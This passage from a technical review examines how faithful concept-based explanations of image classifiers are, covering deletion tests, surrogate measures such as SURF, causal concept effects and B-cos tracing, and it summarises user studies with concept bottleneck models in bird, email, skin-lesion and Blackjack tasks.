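| Sufficiency | Keep only some concepts and see whether the prediction holds | The other concepts are really gone, and the model behaves normally without them |
| Surrogate | Compute the output from the explanation alone and compare it with the model's output | Readers could do the same computation, and the test images include cases that tell rival explanations apart |
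| Change in the image | Add or remove the concept in the picture itself | The edit changes the concept and nothing unrelated |

A concept can be sufficient for a model's answer without being necessary, or necessary without being sufficient. If a model answers "zebra" whenever it detects stripes or hooves, either concept is sufficient for that answer, and neither is necessary when a photograph shows both. If the model requires both, each is necessary but not sufficient. An analyst who removes concepts only one at a time would conclude that the first model uses neither stripes nor hooves.

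### Keeping and removing concepts in a multimodal bottleneck

Shi and colleagues ran both tests on their multimodal bottleneck. To score a class, it multiplies each concept's value for the image by its value for the class name, then adds up the five largest products. The researchers ranked the concepts by their contribution to the score, then either kept only the top ones or removed them. For comparison, they did the same with randomly chosen concepts that contributed positively. The unmodified model was 81.74% accurate on ImageNet and 76.46% accurate on the CUB bird dataset.

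| Dataset and number of concepts | Top concepts kept | Random concepts kept | Top concepts removed | Random concepts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1 | 47.44% | 18.34% | 59.91% | 74.51% |
| ImageNet, 3 | 79.16% | 54.91% | 12.87% | 47.80% |
| ImageNet, 5 | 81.72% | 76.42% | 3.86% | 22.08% |
| Birds, 1 | 40.36% | 19.21% | 43.16% | 58.79% |
| Birds, 3 | 72.59% | 57.24% | 7.58% | 27.24% |
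| Birds, 5 | 76.46% | 75.04% | 2.02% | 8.51% |

The top concepts did better than random ones in every comparison. Random concepts are a demanding control because each prediction uses only about ten concepts and a random choice often includes important ones.

The five-concept result follows almost entirely from the design, because keeping the five largest products for the predicted class leaves that class's sum unchanged and cannot raise the sums for the other classes. The results for one and three concepts are more informative. A single concept was enough to pick the right class out of 1,000 for nearly half the photographs.

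Shi and colleagues also raised the values of the concepts labelled as present in each test image. Accuracy rose from 81.74% to 87.06% on ImageNet and from 76.46% to 83.16% on the birds. When they shuffled the labels among the concepts, accuracy was 81.08% and 53.54%, so the gain depended on raising the right concepts. But their object detector had labelled each training image by looking only for the concepts listed for that image's class. If they labelled the test images the same way, the labels partly revealed the correct class, which produced some of the gain.

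A concept can drive the predictions even if its name doesn't describe it accurately. Shi and colleagues took the pictures with the highest values for 60 of the bird concepts and asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, whether each concept's pictures matched its name. GPT-4o classified them as matching in 66.67% of cases, compared with 30.83% for random pictures.

### Why deletion tests can mislead

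Removing a concept value is simple in a model with a concept layer, but for concepts discovered in an ordinary network, researchers have to choose where to delete the concept and what to replace it with. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, found that nearly every discovery method came with its own test and that nobody had compared the tests with one another. ACE paints the concept's pixels grey, MCD fills them in with plausible content, and HU-MCD masks them inside the network. CRAFT sets the concept's score to zero and rebuilds the activations. CDISCO, which finds directions with singular value decomposition (a relative of PCA), has one test that greys out pixels and another that sets network weights to zero.

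Kumar and Ahuja see two faults in all of them. The first is that no standard replacement value is certain to delete a concept completely without affecting others. Suppose the zebra score is 3 × s, where s is the "stripes" score. Because the stripes direction also responds a little to fur, s is 5 for zebras and 2 for plain horses. Setting s to 0 lowers the zebra score by 15, but replacing the stripes with a horse's coat would lower it by only 9, so the deletion overstates the importance of stripes.

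The other fault is that deletion can produce inputs unlike any in the training data, and a network's behaviour on such inputs may have little to do with how it treats real ones. Kumar and Ahuja cite earlier work in which researchers changed a model's behaviour only on unrealistic inputs, which hid its reliance on undesirable features from explanation methods that used such inputs. Because of these two faults, Kumar and Ahuja avoid deletion tests.

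A deletion test removes concepts in order of importance, so its result depends on their ranking but not on the size of their weights. Weights of 3 and 2 for two concepts give the same result as weights of 300 and 2.

### Why complex surrogates can mislead

Kumar and Ahuja's alternative to deletion tests starts from a formal definition. Let φ(X) be the model's output for an image X, E(X) the explanation, and s a surrogate, meaning a function that computes an output from the explanation. With d as a measure of distance, the error of the explanation is

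average over images of d(φ(X), s(E(X)))

An explanation is completely faithful if the surrogate reproduces the model's output for every input. This is stricter than the definition above because it also counts omissions as errors. "Hooves add 3" would fail because it leaves out the stripes.

The measured match between explanation and model depends on the surrogate. ICE rebuilds the activations from the concept scores and passes them through the original head. Yeh and colleagues do the same, but train a small network to do the rebuilding. No reader could do either calculation in their head, so a good result doesn't show that someone could work out the prediction from the explanation. Neither surrogate uses the importance scores that come with the explanation, so errors in those scores don't affect the result. Both evaluations also measure errors for only one class per image.

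Kumar and Ahuja's measure, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), uses a weighted sum instead:

ŷᵢ = Σₖ αᵢₖ pᵢₖ

Here pᵢₖ is the image's score for the k-th concept of class i, and αᵢₖ is the importance that the explanation gives that concept. SURF then measures two errors over all C classes. The score error is the average absolute difference between the model's class scores and the surrogate's:

(1/C) Σᵢ |yᵢ − ŷᵢ|

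The probability error is half the sum of the differences after both sets of scores become probabilities:

½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − p̂ᵢ|

The error runs from 0 to 1 and is the share of the probability that would have to move between classes to make the surrogate's prediction equal the model's. If the model gives 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the surrogate gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the error is ½ × (0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 0.2.

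To check the measures themselves, Kumar and Ahuja used explanations whose relative faithfulness they knew. The network was a ResNet-50 trained further on Caltech-101, a collection of photographs of 101 kinds of object. Its last layer is already a weighted sum, so copying that layer's weights gives a perfect explanation. They then replaced the importances with random numbers, and finally the directions too. These are the probability errors:

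| Surrogate | Perfect explanation | Random importances | Random importances and directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network, as in Yeh and colleagues | 0.865 | 0.865 | 0.125 |
| Rebuilding the activations, as in ICE | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.882 |
| SURF | 0.000 | 0.862 | 0.883 |

The trained surrogate gave the completely random explanation a far better rating than the perfect one. For the random explanation, its probabilities were close to the model's but its class scores were off by 168 on average, which is a good reason to measure both errors. The ICE surrogate detected random directions but not random importances.

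SURF passed the check, but the check favors it because the perfect explanation has exactly the form of SURF's surrogate. The failures of the other two measures are also less serious if one treats those measures as tests of completeness. Rebuilding the activations tests whether the concept scores contain enough information, regardless of the importances. It is a mistake to report the result as faithfulness.

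### How discovery methods score

Kumar and Ahuja then applied SURF to seven discovery methods, each with five concepts per class. They used the same ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2, a smaller network that detects attributes in photographs of celebrities. The agreement columns show how often the surrogate gave the same answer as the network.

| Method | Objects: score error | Objects: probability error | Objects: agreement | Face attributes: agreement |
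|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | 3.40 | 0.932 | 0.2% | 50.7% |
| ConceptSHAP | 3.28 | 0.882 | 6.3% | 51.0% |
| CRAFT | 3.19 | 0.878 | 90.6% | 19.6% |
| ICE | 3.33 | 0.628 | 98.9% | 76.1% |
| MCD | 2.60 | 0.426 | 99.4% | 96.6% |
| HU-MCD | 1.97 | 0.384 | 99.7% | not tested |
| Sparse autoencoder | 1.04 | 0.195 | 99.2% | 81.9% |

Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful to the network. CDISCO, ConceptSHAP and CRAFT had probability errors about as large as the random explanation's. Agreement on the top class was a poor measure of faithfulness, since ICE reached 98.9% agreement with a probability error of 0.628. On a third task, estimating people's ages, the sparse autoencoder's surrogate differed from the network by 3.67 years on average, while the network's own error was 5.14 years.

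The sparse autoencoder did best on the objects, but it was still unreliable. The supplement to Kumar and Ahuja's *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* repeats the object task on two other networks. The autoencoder's probability error was 0.226 on InceptionV3 and 0.567 on VGG11, although its average score error on VGG11 was only 0.47.

They suggest two causes. Most of the methods find each class's directions using only images of that class, so the zebra directions describe a photograph of a teapot badly, and the zebra score for the teapot comes out wrong. This would explain why a method can get the top class right and the rest of the output wrong. Most of the methods also do not require the concepts to reproduce the class scores. ICE, MCD and HU-MCD do, but only by counting a leftover part that has no interpretation and cannot appear in the explanation.

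Adding concepts did not reliably reduce the two errors. CDISCO, CRAFT, ConceptSHAP and ICE improved only slightly or got worse on at least one of them, while MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily and then levelled off. HU-MCD was more faithful than MCD only when both had few concepts, although its creators had claimed a general advantage on the basis of a deletion test.

The scores are poor partly because importances were used as weights, which they were never meant to be. ConceptSHAP's importances are shares of a completeness score. CRAFT's measure how much the output varies with a concept, so they cannot show that a concept lowers a class score. SURF measures how well the output can be reconstructed from an explanation. A reader cannot do this with these importances alone, but the ranking of the concepts could still be right. Kumar and Ahuja also had to adapt several methods to new tasks and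 rewrite some missing code. SURF applies only to the last layer, so it cannot assess explanations of earlier ones.

Like all surrogate tests, this measure can miss a wrong explanation. It averages the error over test images, so if every hoofed animal in those images grazes, the grazing explanation has an error of zero even if the model doesn't use grazing.

### Changing the concept instead of looking for it

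The grazing problem disappears if someone can change one concept and leave the other alone. Goyal and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define the causal concept effect of a yes-or-no concept C on a classifier f as

CaCE(C, f) = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

E is the average over images I from the process that generates them. The expression do(C = 1) means setting the concept to "present" in that process, whatever its value would otherwise have been. Statisticians call the same quantity the average treatment effect, as in a medical trial that assigns patients to a drug at random.

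Comparing images that happen to have the concept with images that lack it can give a very different answer. Suppose a collection has 50 striped animals, 45 of them on grass, and 50 plain animals, 5 of them on grass. A classifier ignores stripes and gives "zebra" a probability of 0.9 if it detects grass and 0.1 otherwise. Its average output is

striped animals: 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

plain animals: 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18

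Painting stripes on every animal, or removing them all, would not change the model's output, so the causal concept effect of stripes is 0, even though the difference of 0.64 makes them look decisive. The effect of grass is 0.8.

For a concept with N values, Goyal and colleagues choose a base value b and average the differences from it:

(1/N) Σₙ (E[f(I) | do(C = n)] − E[f(I) | do(C = b)])

If a knee model gives an average grade of 1 when bone spurs are absent, 1.6 when they are mild and 2.2 when they are severe, the effect relative to "absent" is (0 + 0.6 + 1.2) / 3 = 0.6. For a single image, the effect is calculated relative to the image's own label.

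Measuring the effect in a table takes one edit per row. With the formula 2 × stripes + 3 × hooves, changing the stripes cell from 1 to 0 lowers every zebra's score by exactly 2. A photograph has no such cell, and nobody has access to the process that produced it. The definition also requires a decision about what should change along with the concept. Setting "raining" to 1 in the real process would produce wet streets as well as falling drops, so painting only the drops into a photograph measures a different effect.

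Artificial images avoid the difficulty because the person who draws them controls every property, but results on coloured shapes may not carry over to photographs. Shifting the activations along a CAV avoids having to repaint the image, but the CAV for stripes may also point partly towards grass. An analyst could instead train a generator to produce matching pictures with and without stripes, but the measured effect would then include the effect of anything else the generator changes.

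A sham edit, which repaints the original content with the same tool, partly corrects for the traces the tool leaves. Suppose replacing a zebra's stripes with a plain coat lowers the zebra probability from 0.9 to 0.5, while repainting the original stripes lowers it only from 0.9 to 0.8. If the tool leaves similar traces both times, those traces account for about 0.1 of the first drop and the stripes for about 0.3.

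### Is a bottleneck faithful by construction?

Kumar and Ahuja write that building the explanation into the model removes the need for faithfulness checks. This is true of the head of a concept bottleneck. If a knee model computes 0.5 + 1.0 × spur + 0.5 × narrowing and nothing else reaches the head, then a spur value of 0.9 adds exactly 0.9 to the grade. An explanation that lists all the concept values and weights reproduces the computation. It no longer does so if it shows only the largest contributions or if the model has a side channel.

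The step from pixels to concepts has no such guarantee. The head's formula can't be used to tell whether the 0.9 came from the bone's outline, the rest of the knee or a mark on the film. Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) point out in *FaCT* that the part of a bottleneck that detects the concepts remains uninterpretable. This is a practical concern, because in the locality tests hiding a bird's tail changed the predicted tail colour hardly more than hiding something else did.

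Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptSMILE*, audited this step for three concepts in photographs of the retina: lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc (the spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye). They used 40 images, ten from each of four datasets. They obtained concept scores separately from MedSAM, a model that outlines structures in medical images, and from a vision–language model that answered a fixed question about the three concepts in words. They divided each image into about seven regions, made 50 copies with different regions blacked out, and recorded how the concept scores changed. They measured faithfulness as the correlation between how strongly the masking affected a concept's evidence and how much the concept's score changed.

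| Source and concept | Correlation across the four datasets | Datasets where it was significant (p < 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| MedSAM, lesions | 0.41 to 0.62 | 2 |
| MedSAM, vessels | 0.13 to 0.50 | 0 |
| MedSAM, optic disc | 0.31 to 0.49 | 1 |
| Vision–language model, lesions | 0.18 to 0.45 | 0 |
| Vision–language model, vessels | 0.58 to 0.71 | 4 |
| Vision–language model, optic disc | 0.17 to 0.38 | 0 |

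These figures use one of the study's two ways of weighting the masked copies, and the other gave similar correlations. The results support checking each concept separately, because neither source was reliable for all three. Ten images per dataset is a small sample, though, and an image with black patches doesn't look like a real retina. Vessels also run through most of the eye, so blacking out almost any region hides some of them. A vessel score that fell whenever the image got darker might therefore do well on this test.

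In the audit's stability test, Mollapour and colleagues added a date or a hospital logo to the image and measured the overlap between the old and new explanations, from 0 to 1. The vision–language model's lesion explanations had an overlap of at least 0.98 after the date was added, yet its lesion scores did not respond significantly to the masking in any dataset. Stability is therefore weak evidence of faithfulness, since a score that barely depends on the image will also be stable.

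Mollapour and colleagues also fitted surrogates to predict how a concept score changes depending on which image regions are masked. For MedSAM, a weighted sum explained about 65% of the variation and a model made of many decision trees explained 85%. For the vision–language model, the figures were 36% and 51%. The more accurate surrogate is also harder to follow, a trade-off that Kumar and Ahuja criticise. The study did not involve a diagnosis, so it tests whether concept scores respond to the image, not whether any medical decision depends on them.

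### Tracing a prediction back to the pixels

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues designed FaCT, short for "faithful concept traces", so that both steps can be broken down exactly. They start from a B-cos network, whose units compute

output = (w · x) × |cos(w, x)|^(B−1)

where x is the input, w is a weight vector of length one, and B is a constant that sets how strongly the unit favours inputs pointing in the same direction as w. For a given input, the cosine is just a number, so the unit acts as a weighted sum whose weights depend on that input. With B = 2, w = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (5, 0), the product is 3 and the cosine is 0.6, so the output is 1.8. The weights (0.36, 0.48) give the same result. A stack of such layers is again a weighted sum for each input.

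They insert a sparse autoencoder without constant terms into this network and pass only the rebuilt activations to the later layers. Every class score is then exactly the sum of concept contributions, and every concept's activation is exactly the sum of pixel contributions. There is no fidelity error because the model uses the rebuilt activations. In one photograph of a school bus, an early-layer concept for yellow contributed 4.3% of the "school bus" score. On ImageNet, the autoencoders lowered accuracy by less than 3% compared with the original B-cos networks.

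All classes share the same concepts, so the concepts can help explain a mistake. In a photograph of basketball that the model labelled as volleyball, concepts for balls, jerseys, people in shirts and limbs contributed to the scores for both classes. Each class also had one concept that contributed only to its own score.

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues tested the contributions by deleting concepts from the most to the least important. The class score and the accuracy fell much faster with their ranking than with rankings from gradients or from CRAFT's measure. Kumar and Ahuja's objection about replacement values is weaker here, because most concepts in a sparse autoencoder are at zero for most images, which makes zero a natural value for "absent". But Parchami-Araghi and colleagues found a small set of concepts that contribute to every decision, for which zero is not a normal value. Deleting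 just a few concepts at one layer sharply reduced accuracy. When they repeated the test without deleting this set, their ranking still did better than the others.

An exact contribution is also different from the effect of removing a concept. For the same unit and the input (3, 4), the cosine is 1, and the output of 5 splits into contributions of 1.8 and 3.2. Setting the 3 to zero changes the cosine to 0.8 and the output to 3.2 × 0.8 = 2.56, so the output falls by 2.44 rather than 1.8. The split correctly describes how the unit reached 5, but it does not predict the unit's output for a different input.

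The pixel contributions show where a concept's activation came from, but the reader or a tool such as CLIP-Dissect has to name the concept. The exactness applies only to networks built this way. A hospital that wants to understand a classifier it already uses would have to replace it with a B-cos model, and the explanation would then describe the new model.

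## Whether people do better with concept explanations

A concept explanation can be accurate, complete and faithful without helping people make better decisions. Suppose a model tells two species of sparrow apart and gets 8 of 10 photographs right. Someone who always accepts its answer also gets 8 right. To do better, they have to reject more of its wrong answers than its right ones. Reading that the model found no striped chest helps a person who looks at the chest, sees stripes and knows that stripes matter, but not someone who can't make out the chest, already knows the species or ignores the explanation. A list of correctly detected concepts may even do harm by making a wrong prediction look well founded.

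### Four outcomes that studies measure

| Outcome | What researchers record | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | Ratings of explanations, or of trust and confidence | Whether people perform any better |
| Predicting the output | How often people correctly guess the model's answer | Whether they can tell when that answer is wrong |
| Joint accuracy | The share of people's final answers, given with the model's help, that are right | Whether a gain comes from the concepts or from the prediction shown with them |
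| Reliance on a wrong model | How often people accept a wrong answer | Whether they would have made the same mistake alone |

The last outcome is the hardest to measure. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a survey of studies that mostly recruited online workers, lists the share of decisions on which a person and a model agree as a common measure. Agreement alone can reveal some over-reliance. If a model is right 80% of the time and a person agrees with it 90% of the time, they accept at least half of its mistakes.

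A more exact way to measure reliance is to record a person's decision before and after they see the model's advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines over-reliance as switching from a correct decision to follow wrong advice, and correct reliance as switching from a wrong decision to follow correct advice. If the first decision already matches the advice, the final decision can't be used to measure reliance.

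### Preference, trust and confidence

Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025), in *Interactivity x Explainability*, showed 24 people mock-up explanations of a bird classifier. Some were static, and others let people filter the contents, point at a concept to see where it was in the photograph, or edit the bird and watch the explanation change. Sixteen participants found the static concept explanations confusing. People preferred the version that let them point at concepts over the static one. Twelve found the editing overwhelming, although six used it to correct a misunderstanding. The versions did not differ significantly in how well people felt they understood the model. The study didn't test whether anyone identified birds or predicted the classifier's answers more accurately.

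Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, found that dermatologists were more confident in their diagnoses, and trusted the system more, when it gave reasons in dermatological terms. This, too, is an improvement only if the extra trust goes to correct predictions. The group also assessed diagnostic accuracy in this study and in a 2025 study described below.

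### Predicting a model and finding what it uses

In the 2022 test by Ramaswamy and colleagues, people who marked concepts in a photograph were only slightly better at identifying a scene classifier's prediction than people who saw example images. Results varied widely within each group, with standard deviations of 22 to 30 percentage points, and the researchers concluded that concepts offered little or no advantage. The task was also easier than predicting a model's output unaided, because people only had to spot the concepts and the computer added them up.

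*ConSim* (2025) defines simulatability as the extent to which a user can correctly and efficiently predict a method's results, and uses language models in place of users. This substitution makes it practical to compare many explanation methods, but the results are evidence about people only if language models misread explanations in the same ways people do.

Finding out which properties a model relies on is a related task, and here discovered concepts did badly. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, drew two kinds of abstract animal, which differed in the position of their legs. They made colour and block shape partly predictive too, and checked that the network's answers depended on all three. Online participants then judged whether each of five properties was relevant. One group saw a simple grid of images sorted by the network's score.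 Another saw rows of images, each showing one picture that a generator had altered step by step to change the score, and a third saw concepts that matrix factorisation had found in the network, with the matching regions highlighted. Of 240 participants, 192 gave usable answers:

| Explanation | All five properties | Legs (relevant) | Colour (relevant) | Background (irrelevant) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
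| Grid of images | 80.8% | 85.9% | 59.2% | 95.8% |
| Altered images | 84.5% | 100.0% | 82.3% | 79.0% |
| Discovered concepts | 32.2% | 45.8% | 32.2% | 18.6% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the concepts misled people. Their written answers suggest this happened because they expected a relevant feature to be highlighted alone, but the highlighting often covered the whole animal, and colour and shape occupy the same pixels. The five concepts were only weakly correlated with the network's score (0.21 to 0.34), so part of the failure may be due to the concepts rather than to how people read them.

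Discovery methods have improved since then. Participants in the 2025 study by Grobrügge and colleagues matched image regions to concepts far more often when the concepts followed the outlines of objects. But matching a region to a concept is easier than working out what a classifier depends on, and the newer methods have not yet been shown to help people with that harder task.

### Two large studies of concept bottlenecks

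*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) reports the largest test of joint accuracy with concepts. Bogani, Debole and colleagues recruited participants online and kept 705 after removing those who failed attention checks or repeatedly left the page. In one study, 363 people judged whether emails were fraudulent, using concepts such as "time pressure". In the other, 342 people judged whether a photograph showed a Le Conte's sparrow or a Savannah sparrow, using six concepts such as "striped chest" and "white throat".

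The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four conditions: no support, the model's prediction alone, the prediction with its concepts, or the prediction with concepts that the person could change to see the prediction update. Everyone classified ten items, eight of which the model got right. Participants received no feedback, and the five most accurate people in each condition won £5.

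| Participants' accuracy | No support | Prediction only | With fixed concepts | With changeable concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 76% | 81% | 83% | 83% |
| Birds | 73% | 79% | 82% | 83% |
| Birds the model got right | 74% | 85% | 90% | 89% |

With the emails, all three kinds of support beat no support and did not differ significantly from one another. With the birds, both concept conditions beat no support (p = 0.016 for fixed concepts and 0.005 for changeable ones), while the prediction alone did not. However, neither concept condition was significantly better than the prediction alone (82% and 83% against 79%).

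All significant gains on the birds came from photographs the model got right. On the two it got wrong, people with changeable concepts were right 60% of the time. The averages imply roughly 65% to 73% for people without support and 46% to 54% for people with fixed concepts. These differences were not significant, but the pattern is what over-reliance would produce. On emails, fixed concepts did help people resist the model's errors. When the model was wrong, people with fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the prediction (p = 0.047).

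About a third of the people who could change concepts never did so. Leaving them out raised accuracy on the birds from 83% to 86%, significantly better than the prediction alone (p = 0.049), but made no difference on the emails. The researchers acknowledge that people who chose to interact may have been more motivated, but doubt that this fully explains the result, because motivated people should also have done better on the emails. That reply is only partly convincing, since extra effort may help more when the evidence is visible in a photograph. The claim that interactive concepts beat a prediction alone therefore rests on a self-selected subgroup and a p-value just under 0.05.

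Being able to change concepts also made people more confident about the birds than having no support did (median 4 versus 3 on a scale from 0 to 6). Overall trust did not differ between the three kinds of support. In both studies, however, people who had changed concepts were less inclined than people who saw only the prediction to agree that the system could outperform a novice. Seeing the system's mistakes may have lowered their trust, which would be reasonable given that the model is wrong one time in five.

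### Doctors and card players

Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, tested 76 dermatologists on 16 magnified images of melanomas and harmless moles. The doctors first saw only the system's diagnosis, and in a second phase they also saw an explanation that named the relevant characteristics and marked where they were. Balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on melanomas and accuracy on moles, rose from 79.9% to 82.7% (p = 0.013). Thirty-four doctors improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

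This study is the best evidence that concept explanations can help experts, because it compares them with a plain prediction rather than with no help. But the doctors always saw the explanations in the second phase, on images they had already diagnosed, so some of the gain could come from a second look. Showing half the doctors the explanations first would have separated the effect of the explanations from that of the second look.

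In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) gave 12 doctors with expertise in dermatology a bottleneck model with 22 skin concepts. Each doctor diagnosed ten images, on which the model was 70% accurate. The doctors averaged 78.3%, but they all had the model's help, so the study did not measure how accurate they would have been without it.

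Their second study had 104 participants, mostly university staff and students, who played Blackjack with a model that read pictures of the cards and suggested a move. The concepts included the total of the player's hand. With an accurate model, players chose the best move 84.6% of the time when they saw only the suggestion and 91.0% when they also saw the concepts. With a less accurate model, they did so 78.1% and 81.4% of the time. The gain from concepts was significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.042), although each group had only 13 people. Letting players change the concepts brought no significant further gain.

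### Corrections from people who are unsure or mistaken

The early bottleneck tests simulated an expert who always supplied the true concept values. Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023) questioned that assumption in *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*. They asked 89 online workers to label bird photographs with probabilities. For a beak, someone might answer 70% dagger-shaped and 30% pointed. Each person labelled 28 groups of concepts for two photographs, giving 4,984 answers. Most people were reasonably well calibrated (their probabilities roughly matched how often they were right), but a few were far off. On average, the workers rated unlikely values too low and likely values too high.

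The researchers then fed these answers to trained models as corrections. Some answers made a wrong prediction right, and others made a right prediction wrong. Training the models on uncertain labels had reduced this problem but not removed it. The workers never saw the models, so the experiment tests how models respond to human labels, not how people and models decide together.

Live corrections have since had mixed results. In the skin study by Furby and colleagues, seven of the 12 doctors made 93 changes to concept values, and only 14 of these altered the model's diagnosis. The changes mostly maintained or improved the accuracy of the concepts, but the model's diagnoses did not generally improve. In Blackjack, players' corrections helped the less accurate model and tended to make the accurate one worse. The researchers suggest that the models weighted the concepts differently from the people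 correcting them.

People also change concepts for reasons that a simulated expert does not have. Furby and colleagues classed 45 of the doctors' 93 changes and 160 of the card players' 243 as adjustments rather than simple corrections, because people had moved a value part of the way or changed it repeatedly. Often these people were exploring how the model would react. The study's interface used sliders, which let people express doubt, but *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* argues that intermediate values are hard to interpret for a concept that is either true or false.

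The skin study also found that doctors agreed with the model's first diagnosis on 65.6% of the images where they changed a concept and 81.8% of the others. Furby and colleagues take this as a sign that changing concepts brought trust closer to the model's true accuracy of 70%. However, doctors may have changed concepts on the images where they already doubted the model.

In the sparrow study, people changed 33% of the concepts that the model had detected wrongly and 5% of those it had detected correctly. For emails, where a concept such as "problem alert" is a matter of opinion, the figures were 22% and 9%. People were right on 88% of the birds for which they changed a concept and 79% of the rest. For emails, the difference was not significant. Since people chose when to make changes, these comparisons can't show that the changes caused the higher accuracy on birds.

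Medical studies still often simulate human corrections. *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026) replaced every wrong concept prediction in a cancer-imaging model with the true label. The probability of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one rose by 0.011 for breast masses, 0.034 for calcifications and 0.139 for lung nodules. The researchers acknowledge that this assumes someone knows which predictions are wrong. *RadPRISM* (2026) asked readers to check concept labels on chest x-rays. On one dataset, they judged 98% of the pacemaker labels correct, but only 77% of the feeding-tube labels. These ratings show which labels a doctor would need to check most carefully, but they don't measure whether checking them improves diagnoses.

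### Users and tasks that studies have covered

Most participants in these studies were online workers, students or university staff, and the experts were almost all dermatologists. The decisions had few options: two sparrow species, two kinds of skin growth, three moves in Blackjack or four candidate scenes. With more options, people might be less sure and gain more from support, but they would also have more concepts to check. None of the studies of joint accuracy tested patients affected by a decision, or radiologists correcting a model's reading of knee x-rays, the original example for concept bottlenecks. None followed people over months of ordinary work, in which they would learn when to trust the model.

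The concepts in the sparrow study were also unusually clean. The researchers used only photographs in which all six concepts were clearly visible, and they checked the true values by hand. Bottlenecks that get their labels from image–text models often have much less accurate concepts, and no study here measured how people make decisions using them. The 2026 researchers suspect that users would lose trust in a model that often misidentifies concepts, even if its final predictions were good, and their exploratory analyses are consistent with this.
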